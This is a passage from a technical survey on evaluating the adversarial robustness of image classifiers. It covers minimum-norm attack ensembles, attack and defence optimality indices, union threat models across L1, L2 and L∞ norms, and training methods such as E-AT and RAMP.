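*MultiRobustBench* (2023) tests models against spatial distortions and colour changes as well as norm-bounded attacks, with each attack at 20 strengths. All 16 defended models it tested did worse than random guessing against the worst of these attacks. This criterion is harsh, since one strong attack is enough to fail it, but the result shows that none of the defences was robust in general.

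### Ranking models without choosing a radius

The scores in the table depend on the radii, and a different radius can reverse a comparison. Scionis and colleagues therefore used minimum-norm attacks to plot, for every ε, the share of images that need a change larger than ε to be misclassified. This robustness curve starts at the model's ordinary accuracy and falls to zero as ε grows.

The ranking of two models can change with the L2 radius. At a radius of 0.5, a model by Wang and colleagues has 71.1% robust accuracy and one by Maini and colleagues has 58.9%, but at larger radii the order reverses. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the 20 CIFAR-10 models at ten L2 radii, and 17 of the models moved by at least five places in the ranking. Some of these changes may mean little, because many models have similar scores at very small or very large radii.

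The Defense Optimality Index gives each model one score per norm. It is the area under the model's curve divided by the area under the curve of a hypothetical best defence, which is as hard to fool on each image as the model in the collection that is hardest to fool on that image. By this measure, the models by Maini and by Wang are almost level under L2, at 60.4% and 59.5%.

The next table gives the ranks of seven of the 20 CIFAR-10 models by this index. The L0 column counts changed colour values, not pixels.

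| Model | Trained for | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sTRADES | L0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Maini and colleagues | L1, L2 and L∞ | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| Jiang and colleagues | L1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| Rade and colleagues | L2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Rebuffi and colleagues | L∞ | 8 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Gowal and colleagues | L∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| Rade and colleagues | L∞ | 19 | 16 | 13 | 9 |

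No CIFAR-10 model ranks near the top under all four norms. The model by Rebuffi and colleagues comes closest, but a model with a respectable rank can still have poor robustness, as this one does under L1, where it ranks seventh with 14.7% accuracy under AutoAttack.

The L0 column is also less certain than the others. It places the L1-trained model by Jiang and colleagues above sAT, which came fourth. But in the 20-pixel test by Zhong and Liu, sAT led by 36.2% to 16.8%. The two tests differ in what they count, their range of budgets and their attacks, and it isn't clear which difference reversed the order.

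### ImageNet models that do well under all four norms

All ten ImageNet models were trained only against L∞ attacks, but they fall into two distinct groups under the other norms. Three of the strongest come from *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023), which studied how a network's architecture and training affect its robustness to unseen attacks. The table gives AutoAttack results for seven of the ten, along with their Defense Optimality Index for L0.

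| Model | L∞, 4/255 | L2, 3 | L1, 40 | L0 index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, model 1 | 51.3% | 34.3% | 40.9% | 73.8% |
| Singh and colleagues, model 2 | 53.8% | 31.6% | 36.1% | 68.5% |
| Singh and colleagues, model 3 | 53.0% | 31.4% | 35.2% | 68.2% |
| Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues | 53.9% | 20.3% | 34.5% | 72.6% |
| Debenedetti and colleagues | 46.0% | 27.5% | 36.0% | 63.5% |
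| Chen and Lee | 45.2% | 6.5% | 8.6% | 21.3% |
| Salman and colleagues | 39.1% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 12.8% |

The models by Debenedetti and by Chen differ by less than one point under L∞ but by 27 points under L1, so someone choosing between them by their L∞ scores could not foresee the L1 gap.

Scionis and colleagues don't investigate what the stronger group has in common, but controlled comparisons by Singh and colleagues suggest that the kind of network is one factor. They tested two networks of similar size, a ResNet-50 (an older convolutional design) and a small vision transformer, both from an earlier study by Bai and colleagues with equally long adversarial training. Their L∞ scores were close, at 35.5% for the ResNet-50 and 36.6% for the transformer, but the transformer scored much higher under L2 (41.4% versus 18.2%) and L1 (21.8% versus 3.9%).

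Another factor is the stem, the part of the network that first processes the pixels. Many modern networks use a patch stem, which cuts the image into squares and turns each one into a list of numbers in a single step. A convolutional stem shrinks the image gradually through several layers with small filters. Singh and colleagues swapped one for the other and trained both versions for L∞ robustness. The table gives robust accuracy at radii of 4/255, 2 and 75; only the L∞ radius matches the table above. ConvNeXt is a modernised convolutional network, and ViT-S and ViT-B are a small and a large vision transformer.

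| Network and training | Stem | L∞ | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T, basic | patch | 37.1% | 28.9% | 8.8% |
| ConvNeXt-T, basic | convolutional | 37.6% | 40.2% | 18.6% |
| ConvNeXt-T, full recipe | patch | 48.6% | 38.0% | 14.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T, full recipe | convolutional | 49.5% | 48.4% | 24.5% |
| ViT-S, full recipe | patch | 44.0% | 37.5% | 15.1% |
| ViT-S, full recipe | convolutional | 48.1% | 50.4% | 26.7% |
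| ViT-B, shorter training | patch | 50.0% | 52.1% | 33.1% |
| ViT-B, shorter training | convolutional | 52.6% | 54.4% | 31.2% |

With basic training, the new stem raised ConvNeXt-T's L∞ score by half a point and more than doubled its L1 score. But it lowered ViT-B's L1 score by about two points. Singh and colleagues leave open why the stem has such a large effect.

The full recipe starts from a network trained on unaltered images, uses heavily distorted training images, and trains for longer. With the patch stem, starting from a trained network raised ConvNeXt-T's L1 score from 8.8% to 18.9%. Adding the distorted images then raised its L∞ score from 41.6% to 46.5% but lowered its L1 score to 14.9%. With the convolutional stem, adding them raised both scores. A change that improves the benchmark score can therefore make a model weaker under another norm.

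Two of the five models in the stronger group come from other teams, so this recipe isn't the only way to reach that level. Singh and colleagues also tested three transformer-based models by Debenedetti and colleagues, which reached L1 scores of about 23%. Singh and colleagues ran no L0 tests, so the only evidence that these design choices help against few-pixel changes is that their models also rank well against them.

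### Estimating how much an attack misses

All these scores are upper bounds, and nobody knows the true robustness curves. One way to judge an attack is to compare it with the best result from a large pool of attacks. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) introduced such a measure, which Scionis and colleagues call the Attack Optimality Index.

For each image, the reference takes the smallest successful change that any attack in the pool found. The index is

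(ρ₀ · ε_max − A_attack) / (ρ₀ · ε_max − A_pool),

where ρ₀ is the model's accuracy without an attack, ε_max is the radius at which the pool's curve reaches zero, and the two A terms are the areas under the curves of the attack and the pool, up to ε_max. An attack that matches the pool on every image scores 100%. One that never succeeds within ε_max scores 0%.

Suppose a model classifies four images correctly, and the pool consists of attacks A and B. The smallest changes they find are these:

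| Image | Attack A | Attack B | Best of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

Here ρ₀ is 1 and ε_max is 1.6. The area under a curve is the average size of the changes, counting anything above 1.6 as 1.6. The area is 0.925 for the pool, 1.025 for attack A and 1.05 for attack B. Attack A's index is (1.6 − 1.025)/(1.6 − 0.925) = 85%, attack B's is 81%, and the two together score 100%.

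The example also shows a weakness of the index, which gives little weight to the images on which the model is hardest to fool. On image 4, attack A needs a change of 2.0 where 1.6 is enough, but it isn't penalized because the index counts both values as 1.6. In general, the closer an image's smallest known change is to ε_max, the smaller the penalty for an attack that fails to find it.

### Choosing attacks within a query limit

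Scionis and colleagues built their pool from seven minimum-norm attacks, including σ-zero for L0 and, for the other norms, their own minimum-norm version of APGD, which shrinks its radius after each success and widens it after each failure. Most attacks also ran from five random starting points, and all ran with each of the nine most likely wrong classes as a target. Each run had up to 1,000 queries, counting both forward and backward passes through the network.

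Running the whole pool on every new model would take too much computation, so they used a greedy procedure to pick a cheaper ensemble for each norm:

1. Start with no queries for any attack.
2. Consider every way of raising one run's allowance to a higher multiple of 100 queries. For each, compute how much the ensemble's index would rise, averaged over 17 training models, and divide by the number of added queries.
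3. Make the increase with the highest gain per query. Repeat until the total reaches the limit or nothing improves the index.

For example, if 400 more queries for one attack would raise the index by four points and 100 more for another would raise it by two, the procedure picks the second option, which gains twice as much per query. The procedure may not find the best ensemble, because it never removes queries it has already given to an attack.

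The ensembles were limited to 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image, and each larger ensemble extends the smaller one. The largest L0 ensemble uses 8,500 of its 12,000 queries for σ-zero. The L1 ensemble uses 9,000 for the new version of APGD, while the L2 ensemble's queries are spread more widely. On 13 models not used in the selection, the average index was within 0.4 points of its value on the training models.

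An evaluator can start with the smallest ensemble and continue only if the result is close. Scionis and colleagues compare two CIFAR-10 models under L∞. After 4,000 queries, the curve for the model by Maini and colleagues was already entirely below the curve for the model by Gowal and colleagues after 12,000. More queries could only lower the Maini curve, so Scionis and colleagues conclude that no further queries could reverse the result. This assumes that the Gowal curve is final, but a stronger attack might lower it too.

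### How much AutoAttack leaves at each norm

At the standard radii, how the 12,000-query ensemble compares with AutoAttack depends strongly on the norm. The table shows how many points lower the robust accuracy of the 13 held-out models was under the ensemble than under AutoAttack. A negative number means AutoAttack was stronger.

| Norm | Average, all 13 | Average, 8 on CIFAR-10 | Average, 5 on ImageNet | Largest reduction |
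|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| L2 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 2.9 | 4.8 |
| L1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 2.5 |

This pool provides almost no evidence that AutoAttack overestimates robust accuracy under L∞. On average, it does so by at least these amounts under L1 and L2. The true gaps may be larger, because the new ensembles also give only upper bounds on robust accuracy.

Under L2, the gap between AutoAttack and the largest ensemble depends on how the model was trained. On the eight CIFAR-10 models with some training other than L∞ alone, the two scores are within 0.1 points of each other. On the L∞-trained CIFAR-10 models, except the one that scores zero, the ensemble's score is 0.1 to 1.5 points lower. All the ImageNet models had L∞ training, and there the gap reaches 4.8 points, with the score falling from 20.3% to 15.5% for the model by Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues. AutoAttack's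 L2 version therefore seems reliable for models trained to resist L2 changes, but less reliable for testing whether L∞ robustness carries over to L2.

Twelve of the 13 held-out models were L∞-trained, and the other is sTRADES. The average L2 gain of 1.5 points therefore applies to L∞-trained models, especially those on ImageNet. It would probably be close to zero for L2-trained models.

Computation explains part of the L1 result. AutoAttack used between 219 and 3,682 queries per image on the held-out models under L1, far fewer than 12,000. The 4,000-query ensemble was on average 0.9 points weaker than AutoAttack. Under L2, even the smallest ensemble was about one point stronger. These comparisons still somewhat disadvantage the new ensembles, because they search for the whole curve while AutoAttack concentrates on one radius.

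Over whole curves, the largest ensemble had an index at least as high as AutoAttack's on all 13 models under L1, 12 under L2 and 10 under L∞. Scionis and colleagues had to reconstruct AutoAttack's curves by running it at ten radii per model and connecting the results with straight lines. Where the true curve falls below these lines, the reconstruction makes AutoAttack look weaker than it is, which could account for some of the small differences in index.

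None of this changes the comparison between norms. The largest ensemble reduced the L1 score of the model by Gowal and colleagues by only 1.3 points, from 9.1% to 7.8%, whereas the model scores 57 points lower under L1 than under L∞.

### Why an index near 100% can mislead

The index compares an attack with other attacks, not with the true smallest changes. If a third attack is added to the four-image example and finds changes of 0.3, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, the index of attacks A and B together falls from 100% to 58%. At a radius of 0.8, the model's robust accuracy is 50% under A and B together and 0% under the new attack.

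Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their pool contains only gradient attacks, so it can't reliably test models that mask their gradients. If a defence disrupts all the attacks in the same way, they all find similarly large perturbations and the index stays high. AutoAttack at least includes the gradient-free Square Attack.

In the L0 results, the largest ensemble has its lowest index among the held-out models on sTRADES, at 98.1%. This shows that the ensemble reproduces nearly everything the pool can find, but the pool itself may miss adversarial examples. It lacks random search, which far outperformed Sparse-PGD on this model, and it uses σ-zero's default settings, which were much weaker there than softened ones.

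Results for the related model sAT show that the L0 estimates were still changing after 4,000 queries. Between 4,000 and 12,000 queries, sAT's Defense Optimality Index fell from 60.3% to 56.8%, while that of the L1-trained model by Jiang and colleagues rose from 59.8% to 63.4%, overtaking sAT. The extra queries lowered sAT's measured robustness more than that of most other models, which suggests that the small ensemble had overestimated sAT's robustness by more than most.

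The pool also contains no patch attacks. A pool of gradient attacks might do better on patches than on scattered pixels, since LOAP and Sparse-PGD both beat random search on patches, but the published index values don't cover them. Scionis and colleagues note that their method needs only a distance for each image, so the pool could include black-box and patch attacks once there is a common way to count their queries.

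AutoAttack wasn't in the pool, so it provides a modest outside check. Its index could have exceeded 100% if it had found smaller changes overall than the pool, but this didn't happen for any of the 30 models under any of the three norms. The full pool therefore doesn't miss much that AutoAttack can find, although both could miss the same adversarial examples.

### AttackBench and the Pareto Ensemble Attack

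AttackBench uses the index to rank single attacks instead of building ensembles. Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, allowing each up to 2,000 queries per image. The best attacks on CIFAR-10 had these average indices:

| Norm | Best attack | Index |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero | 98.4% |
| L1 | PDPGD | 93.2% |
| L2 | DDN | 92.9% |
| L∞ | targeted APGD | 97.6% |

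The best single attack falls furthest short under L1 and L2, the norms where larger ensembles later improved on AutoAttack. The high L0 figure needs more caution because Cinà and colleagues had only six implementations for L0, compared with 42 for L2, so σ-zero's score mostly shows that it beat five others.

An attack's score can depend heavily on its implementation. Under L1 on CIFAR-10, the original implementation of APGD had an index of 90.9%, while the version in the widely used ART library had 25.6%. ART's version starts from five random points by default instead of one, which uses up the queries before the attack can try smaller radii. Under L∞ on ImageNet, the original implementation scored 39.1%, while the version in another library, AdvLib, scored 97%. The two used different loss functions by default. Choosing the wrong library can lower the score by far more than the few points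 that separate AutoAttack from the best ensembles.

Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, built a larger pool by taking well-known attacks apart and recombining their components. They combined four loss functions, three ways of weighting the gradient, three norms and four optimisers, with or without a random start and with or without a change of variables. This gave 576 attacks, of which 568 were new. They tested the attacks on seven datasets, including network traffic and malware data, under L0, L2 and L∞.

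Their reference is the Pareto Ensemble Attack. For each budget, it takes the attack that leaves the lowest accuracy, and it scores every other attack by the area between that attack's accuracy curve and its own. Unlike AttackBench's reference, it uses the same attack for all images at a given budget, which makes it a more lenient standard when attacks succeed on different images. In the four-image example, attacks A and B each fool the model on a different image at a radius of 0.5. The Pareto Ensemble Attack would give 75% robust accuracy, whereas taking the best result for each image gives 50%.

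It can also include computing time in the budget, which becomes

size of the change + θ · computing time,

where θ sets how much time matters. With θ = 0 the budget is the usual one. A reference of this kind suits questions about an attacker with limited time better than questions about the worst case.

None of the 576 attacks was the best at every budget, and Sheatsley and colleagues state that their reference is relative to the attacks they considered. On MNIST, the best new combination needed 8% less change than the best known L∞ attack to push accuracy below 1%. The reduction was 50% for L2 and 41% for L0, although the only established L0 attack they compared was the old JSMA. This agrees with the newer results in one respect, that L∞ attacks had the least room for improvement.

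They also tested whether attacks that do well in one setting do well in another. Rankings of attacks carried over fairly well within a norm but not between norms, least of all between L0 and L∞. Adversarial training could also change the rankings. On MNIST under L2, the ten best attacks on an ordinary model had a median rank of 445 out of 576 on an adversarially trained one. An ensemble chosen on one set of models may therefore do much worse on a model with a different kind of training. Scionis and colleagues found a 0.4-point difference between the models used to choose the attacks and held-out models, but this is only weak evidence against that possibility, because nearly all the held-out models had the same kind of training as most of those used to choose the attacks.

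## How should robustness to several norm balls at once be measured?

An attacker in a union threat model can use an L∞ perturbation on one image and an L1 perturbation on the next. Separate scores for each norm aren't enough to calculate how many images withstand this attacker, because they don't show which images each attack broke.

### Union, minimum and average

Union accuracy is the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every permitted change in every ball. To estimate it, an evaluator attacks the same images under each norm and counts an image as broken if any attack succeeds.

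Suppose L∞ attacks break three of ten images, L2 attacks break four and L1 attacks break five, so the robust accuracies are 70%, 60% and 50%. If the five images broken by L1 attacks include all those broken by the other attacks, five images survive and union accuracy is 50%. If the failures overlap as little as possible, the twelve failures cover all ten images and union accuracy is zero. In both cases, the average accuracy is 60% and the minimum is 50%. Union accuracy can't exceed the minimum or fall below 100% minus the sum of the error rates.

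Published per-norm scores give only limits on a model's robustness to several norm balls at once. In *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, Maini, Wong and Kolter compared their MNIST models with ABS and Binary ABS, for which they had only per-norm results. The "all attacks" figures they give, 8% for ABS and 39% for Binary ABS, are each model's lowest per-norm score.

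In practice, attacks in different norms often succeed on mostly the same images. Tramèr and Boneh trained a CIFAR-10 model that kept 65.7% accuracy under L∞ attacks, 62.5% under L1 attacks and 61.1% when each image had to withstand both. They suggest that some images are easier to classify robustly whatever the perturbation type. But one of the MNIST models trained by Maini and colleagues had a union accuracy of 42.1%, almost nine points below its lowest per-norm score.

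Average accuracy across attacks describes an attacker who picks the type of perturbation at random, without regard to the image. It can rank models in the wrong order. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) tests CIFAR-10 models against L∞ changes, L2 changes, spatial distortions and colour changes. A model trained only on L∞ attacks averaged 47.1% over the four, and a model trained on L∞ attacks and spatial distortions averaged 45.8%. Their union accuracies, the share of images on which each model withstood all four attacks, were 11.9% and 26.8% respectively.

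One weak attack can inflate measured union accuracy. When Maini and colleagues tuned training settings on MNIST, nearly all their models kept more than 50% accuracy against gradient attacks in all three norms. Most of the drop below 50% came from adding a single gradient-free L1 attack.

An evaluator who needs only robust accuracy over the union of the norm balls can save computation by attacking under one norm at a time and testing each later norm only on the examples that earlier attacks failed to break. AutoAttack runs its four attacks in the same way. This method loses the per-norm scores, which are needed to tell which norm caused a poor result.

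### A task in which L∞ and L1 robustness exclude each other

Training for one norm often reduces robustness under another. Tramèr and Boneh proved that this conflict is unavoidable in a simple task introduced by Tsipras and colleagues.

The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature equals y with probability p₀ ≥ 1/2 and −y otherwise. There are also d weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean yη and variance 1, where η = α/√d with α constant. A single weak feature is almost useless for predicting the label, but many together predict it well.

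With d = 10,000 and α = 2, η is 0.02. The sum of the weak features then has mean 200y and standard deviation 100, so its sign matches the label 97.7% of the time. An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can move this sum by at most 2. An L∞ attacker with a budget of 0.04 can shift every weak feature and move the sum by 400, which gives the weak features the distribution they would have under the opposite label. The L1 attacker can instead change the strong feature from +1 to −1, while the L∞ attacker's budget is too small to reverse its sign.

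Combining the two kinds of feature doesn't help. If the L∞ attacker alters an example labelled +1, its strong feature still indicates +1 but its weak features indicate −1. If the L1 attacker reverses the strong feature of an example labelled −1, the result follows the same distribution but has the opposite label. Any answer a classifier gives is right for one and wrong for the other, so its accuracies under these two attacks add up to exactly 100%. At an L∞ radius of 2η and an L1 radius of 2, no classifier can therefore average more than 50% across the two attacks, which it could also reach by always answering +1.

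The conflict in this task doesn't necessarily carry over to real images, and it was much milder on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and Boneh trained separate models that reached 71.0% under L∞ at radius 4/255 and 66.2% under L1 at radius 7.8. A single model that matched both accuracies, and whose L∞ failures were all among its L1 failures, would have a union accuracy of 66.2%. Their best model reached 61.1%, about 5 points lower. On MNIST the gap was about 19 points, partly because the network had learned to mask its gradients.

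### Attacks that split the budget

The union threat model excludes attackers who combine norms. Tramèr and Boneh also studied an attacker who may use a share β of one norm's budget and 1 − β of the other's, with β chosen separately for each image. With half of each usual CIFAR-10 budget, this attacker could change six colour values across their full range and every other value by 4/255. The changes add up to about 54 and the largest is 1, so the perturbation exceeds both the L1 limit of 12 and the L∞ limit of 8/255, and a test of the union would not include it.

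Mixing perturbations from two norm balls doesn't help an attacker against a linear classifier. The mixed perturbation changes the score by a weighted average of the changes that the two perturbations would cause separately, so its effect can't be greater than the larger of the two.

A non-linear classifier can be far more vulnerable to mixing. Tramèr and Boneh showed this with the same toy task, using α = 2, an L∞ radius of 3/√d and an L1 radius of 3. Their classifier computes

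sign(3 · sign(x₀) + (2/√d) · (x₁ + … + x_d)),

where x₀ is the strong feature. Because it uses only the sign of x₀, an L1 attacker can gain a limited amount by changing x₀, and the rest of the budget has little effect on the weak features. The classifier is right about 65% of the time under the union. An attacker with two thirds of the L∞ budget and one third of the L1 budget has exactly enough to set the strong feature to zero and shift the means of all the weak features to zero. Nothing about the label remains, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

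They then ran mixed attacks on networks trained for the union:

| Dataset | Attacks combined | Accuracy under the union | Accuracy under mixed attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ and L1 | 61.1% | 58.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | L∞ and rotations with shifts | 65.7% | 56.0% |
| MNIST | L∞ and rotations with shifts | 83.8% | 62.6% |

Tramèr and Boneh read the first row as agreeing with the linear theory, in which mixing two norms does not strengthen the attack. The agreement is only approximate, since on at least 31 of the 1,000 test images the mixed attack succeeded where the separate attacks failed. A longer search inside the two balls might also have broken some of these images. Mixing with rotations clearly makes the attack stronger, so a good union score does not show that a model is robust to an attacker who can do both.

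### What L1 and L∞ robustness imply for L2

The mixed perturbations of two norm balls form the convex hull of their union, which consists of both balls and every point on a straight line between them. Croce and Hein (2019), in *Provable robustness against all adversarial Lp-perturbations for p ≥ 1*, calculated the size of the largest L2 ball that fits inside the union and of the largest that fits inside the hull.

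The largest L2 ball inside the union of an L1 ball of radius ε₁ and an L∞ ball of radius ε∞ has radius

√(ε∞² + (ε₁ − ε∞)²/(d − 1)),

where d is the number of colour values. For CIFAR-10, with ε₁ = 12 and ε∞ = 8/255, this is about 0.218, less than half the usual L2 radius of 0.5. Inside the hull, the radius is

ε₁ / √(ε₁/ε∞ − f + f²),

where f is the fractional part of ε₁/ε∞. Here ε₁/ε∞ is 382.5 and f is 0.5, so the radius is 12/√382.25, or about 0.614.

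The larger radius applies to affine classifiers, whose scores are weighted sums of the colour values plus a constant. Let m be the lead of the correct class over a rival, and let w contain the weights of the difference between their scores. If no L1 change of size 12 can close the lead, then 12 · max|w_i| is at most m. If no L∞ change of size 8/255 can close it, then (8/255) · Σ|w_i| is at most m. An L2 change of length r lowers the lead by at most r · √(Σw_i²), and

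Σw_i² ≤ max|w_i| · Σ|w_i| ≤ m² / (12 · 8/255).

So no L2 change shorter than √(12 · 8/255), or 0.6136, can close the lead. The exact formula gives 0.6138.

This result is the basis for E-AT (extreme norm adversarial training), which Croce and Hein (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single Lp-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, proposed as a cheap way to train for the union. They print the hull radius as 0.6178, slightly higher than their formula gives, but either figure exceeds 0.5. If a network behaves roughly like an affine classifier, training on L1 and L∞ attacks should also make it robust to L2 attacks. E-AT therefore uses only these two norms, one per batch of training images. It picks the L1 attack with probability

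err₁ / (err₁ + err∞),

where err₁ and err∞ are the recent error rates under the two attacks. If they are 60% and 40%, the L1 attack gets 60% of the batches.

Croce and Hein tested the assumption by fine-tuning a CIFAR-10 network with different pairs of L∞ and L1 radii, from (16/255, 6) to (4/255, 24). The hull formula gives nearly the same L2 radius for every pair, while the radius of the largest L2 ball inside the union alone ranges from 0.13 to 0.44. The networks all had similar L2 robustness, as the hull formula predicts.

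An evaluation still has to include L2 attacks. Suppose an attacker changes one colour value by 0.1 and all the others by 0.0085. This change has an L2 length of 0.48, which is within the usual limit, but it lies outside both the L1 and L∞ balls. A deep network is at best piecewise affine, and the toy classifier shows that robustness in two balls needn't extend to their convex hull. L2 has rarely been the hardest norm at the usual CIFAR-10 radii for the union-trained models tested so far, but a new defence could be an exception.

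A guarantee requires a large enough affine region around the image. In their earlier paper, Croce and Hein train networks to push the boundaries of these regions, as well as the decision boundaries, away from the training images. This produced the first networks with useful certificates for all Lp norms with p ≥ 1, but they note in their later paper that the method works only for small networks and relatively small radii.

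### Training methods under one test

Adversarial training for the union needs a rule for choosing which perturbation to train on:

- MAX attacks each image under all three norms and trains on the result with the highest loss.
- AVG trains on all three results.
- MSD (multi steepest descent) runs a single attack. At every iteration, it tries one step for each norm, projects each result onto that norm's ball and keeps the one with the highest loss.
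- SAT (stochastic adversarial training) picks one of the three norms at random for each batch.

Tramèr and Boneh introduced MAX and AVG, and Maini and colleagues introduced MSD. MSD reached a union accuracy of 47.0% in its original CIFAR-10 tests, compared with 40.6% for AVG and 34.9% for MAX.

Croce and Hein later trained ResNet-18 networks from scratch with each method. They tested the networks using APGD with both of AutoAttack's losses, at radius 8/255 for L∞, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1, and averaged the results over three training runs.

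| Training | Union | Average | L∞ | L1 | L2 | Unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 6.3% | 38.0% | 48.1% | 6.3% | 59.7% | 84.0% |
| L2 only | 20.9% | 40.5% | 27.3% | 25.3% | 68.7% | 88.9% |
| L1 only | 22.1% | 48.8% | 22.1% | 59.5% | 64.9% | 85.9% |
| SAT | 40.4% | 54.2% | 40.7% | 54.0% | 68.0% | 83.9% |
| AVG | 40.1% | 53.8% | 40.8% | 52.1% | 68.4% | 84.6% |
| MAX | 44.0% | 53.4% | 45.7% | 48.6% | 66.0% | 80.4% |
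| MSD | 43.9% | 53.4% | 44.9% | 49.5% | 65.9% | 81.1% |
| E-AT | 42.4% | 54.2% | 43.0% | 53.0% | 66.4% | 81.9% |

MSD's twelve-point lead over MAX has disappeared, partly because the older attacks had overstated MSD's L1 robustness. But MAX also improved, from 39.4% to 48.6% under L1, even though the newer attacks are stronger. The retrained MAX model must therefore be more robust than the original, perhaps because it was trained with a better L1 attack.

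The average again gives a different ranking from union accuracy. SAT has the joint highest average but a lower union accuracy than MAX, MSD and E-AT. Training on L1 alone comes within five points of MAX in average accuracy but has half its union accuracy.

E-AT is slightly more robust to L2 attacks than MAX and MSD, even though it doesn't train on them. Its main advantage is speed. In a fine-tuning test on the same kind of network, an epoch took 160 seconds with E-AT, 306 with MSD and 466 with MAX, compared with 151 for ordinary L∞ training.

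Fine-tuning makes robustness to a union of norm balls practical for large models. Croce and Hein took an L∞-trained CIFAR-10 network by Gowal and colleagues, with 65.6% accuracy under L∞ and 8.1% under L1, and fine-tuned it with E-AT for three epochs. Its union accuracy rose from 8.1% to 51.2%, while its L∞ accuracy fell by 11.3 points. The fine-tuned model would rank below the original on the standard L∞ leaderboard, despite being robust to a much broader range of perturbations.

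RAMP tries to prevent that loss. Jiang and Singh (2024), in *RAMP*, observed that a single epoch of fine-tuning on L1 attacks destroys much of a network's L∞ robustness. Their method attacks each image under both norms. For images that the network still classifies correctly under the L∞ attack, an extra loss term pulls its predictions under the L1 attack towards its predictions under the L∞ attack. The full loss is

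L = L_max + λ · L_KL,

where L_max is the MAX loss for the two norms, L_KL measures the difference between the two sets of predictions, and λ sets its weight. RAMP also compares the weight updates from adversarial training with those from training on unaltered images, and adds the useful part of the latter.

With a ResNet-18 trained from scratch, RAMP reached a union accuracy of 44.6% and classified 81.2% of unaltered images correctly. Both figures are less than one point above those in the table for MAX, a method from 2019, though the tests differ slightly because Jiang and Singh used the full AutoAttack. Their fine-tuned models did better, reaching up to 53.3% on CIFAR-10 and 29.1% on ImageNet, compared with 51.2% and 26.7% for the best E-AT results.

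Jiang and Singh say they pair L∞ with L1 because these two balls have the largest volumes. But at the usual CIFAR-10 radii, the standard formulas show that the L∞ and L2 balls are the largest. A cube with the same volume would have sides of about 0.063 for the L∞ ball, 0.037 for the L2 ball and 0.021 for the L1 ball. The hull result is a better reason for their choice.

The newest of these methods, *S2O* (2026), regularises training with second-order statistics of the network's weights. Combined with RAMP's framework, it reached the best union accuracy in its comparison at two sets of radii. One set has an L∞ radius of 2/255 and the other has an L2 radius of 1.5. Neither set matches the usual combination, so the results can't be added to the table above.

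### How the radii decide the result

Changing one radius can change which norm most limits union accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 table, L∞ is the hardest norm for every method that trains on several norms. In Croce and Hein's ImageNet tests, which use an L∞ radius of 4/255, an L2 radius of 2 and an L1 radius of 255, L1 is the hardest. After E-AT fine-tuning, a ResNet-50 had 27.3% accuracy under L∞, 41.1% under L2 and 24.0% under L1, with a union accuracy of 21.7%. Other ImageNet studies have used L1 radii of 40 and 75, which would give very different union accuracies for the same network.

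Croce and Hein's ImageNet radii have a geometric justification, since the hull formula gives an L2 radius of almost exactly 2. Both combinations in *S2O* use a larger L2 radius than the formula gives. With L∞ radius 2/255 and L1 radius 12, the largest L2 ball in the hull has radius 0.31, but the test uses 0.5. With L∞ radius 8/255, the largest ball has radius 0.61, but the test uses 1.5. L2 attacks are a much more demanding part of these tests, because even an affine classifier that resists the other two norms could fail under L2.

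Another approach is to choose radii that make the norms equally difficult. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (Eilers, Duhme and Jiang, 2026) sets each radius so that the attack reduces a model's accuracy to one third of its normal value. This suits the paper's purpose of comparing the shapes of perturbations under different norms. It couldn't be used to rank defences if every model had its own radii, because all models would lose the same share of their accuracy by design. An evaluator could instead calibrate the radii on one reference model and keep them fixed for all the others, though the ranking would depend on the reference model chosen.

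With minimum-norm attacks, an evaluator does not have to fix the overall attack strength. For each image, the evaluator could divide the smallest successful change in each norm by that norm's usual radius and keep the lowest ratio. If an image needs an L∞ change of 10/255, an L2 change of 0.6 or an L1 change of 9, the ratios are 1.25, 1.2 and 0.75. The image fails once the attacker is allowed three quarters of the usual radii. Plotting the lowest ratios for all images would give a robustness curve for the union of the three norm balls, but the curve would still depend on the relative sizes of the radii.

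An attacker can also use norms other than the three standard ones. Eilers and colleagues tested ℓp norms with p from 1 to 2 in steps of 0.05, on nine network architectures and four datasets. For p above 1, they used Auto-Frank-Wolfe, an attack by Boreiko and colleagues. Values of p between 1.3 and 1.5 gave the best compromise between perturbations concentrated in few places and ones that vary smoothly across the image.

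Croce and Hein's theorem also covers norms between L1 and L∞. For p = 1.5, an affine classifier that is robust at the usual L1 and L∞ radii is also robust up to an L1.5 radius of about 1.65. For an arbitrary classifier, robustness is guaranteed only within the union of the L1 and L∞ balls, which contains L1.5 balls only up to radius 0.83. The union accuracies reported for MSD, E-AT and RAMP cover only L1, L2 and L∞, so there is no direct evidence of how robust those models are at intermediate norms such as L1.5.

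### MultiRobustBench's two measures

*MultiRobustBench*, by Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, extends the comparison beyond norm balls. Its nine attack types include spatial distortions, colour changes, elastic deformations, JPEG-based changes and changes bounded by LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look. Each type has 20 strengths, for a total of 180 attacks.

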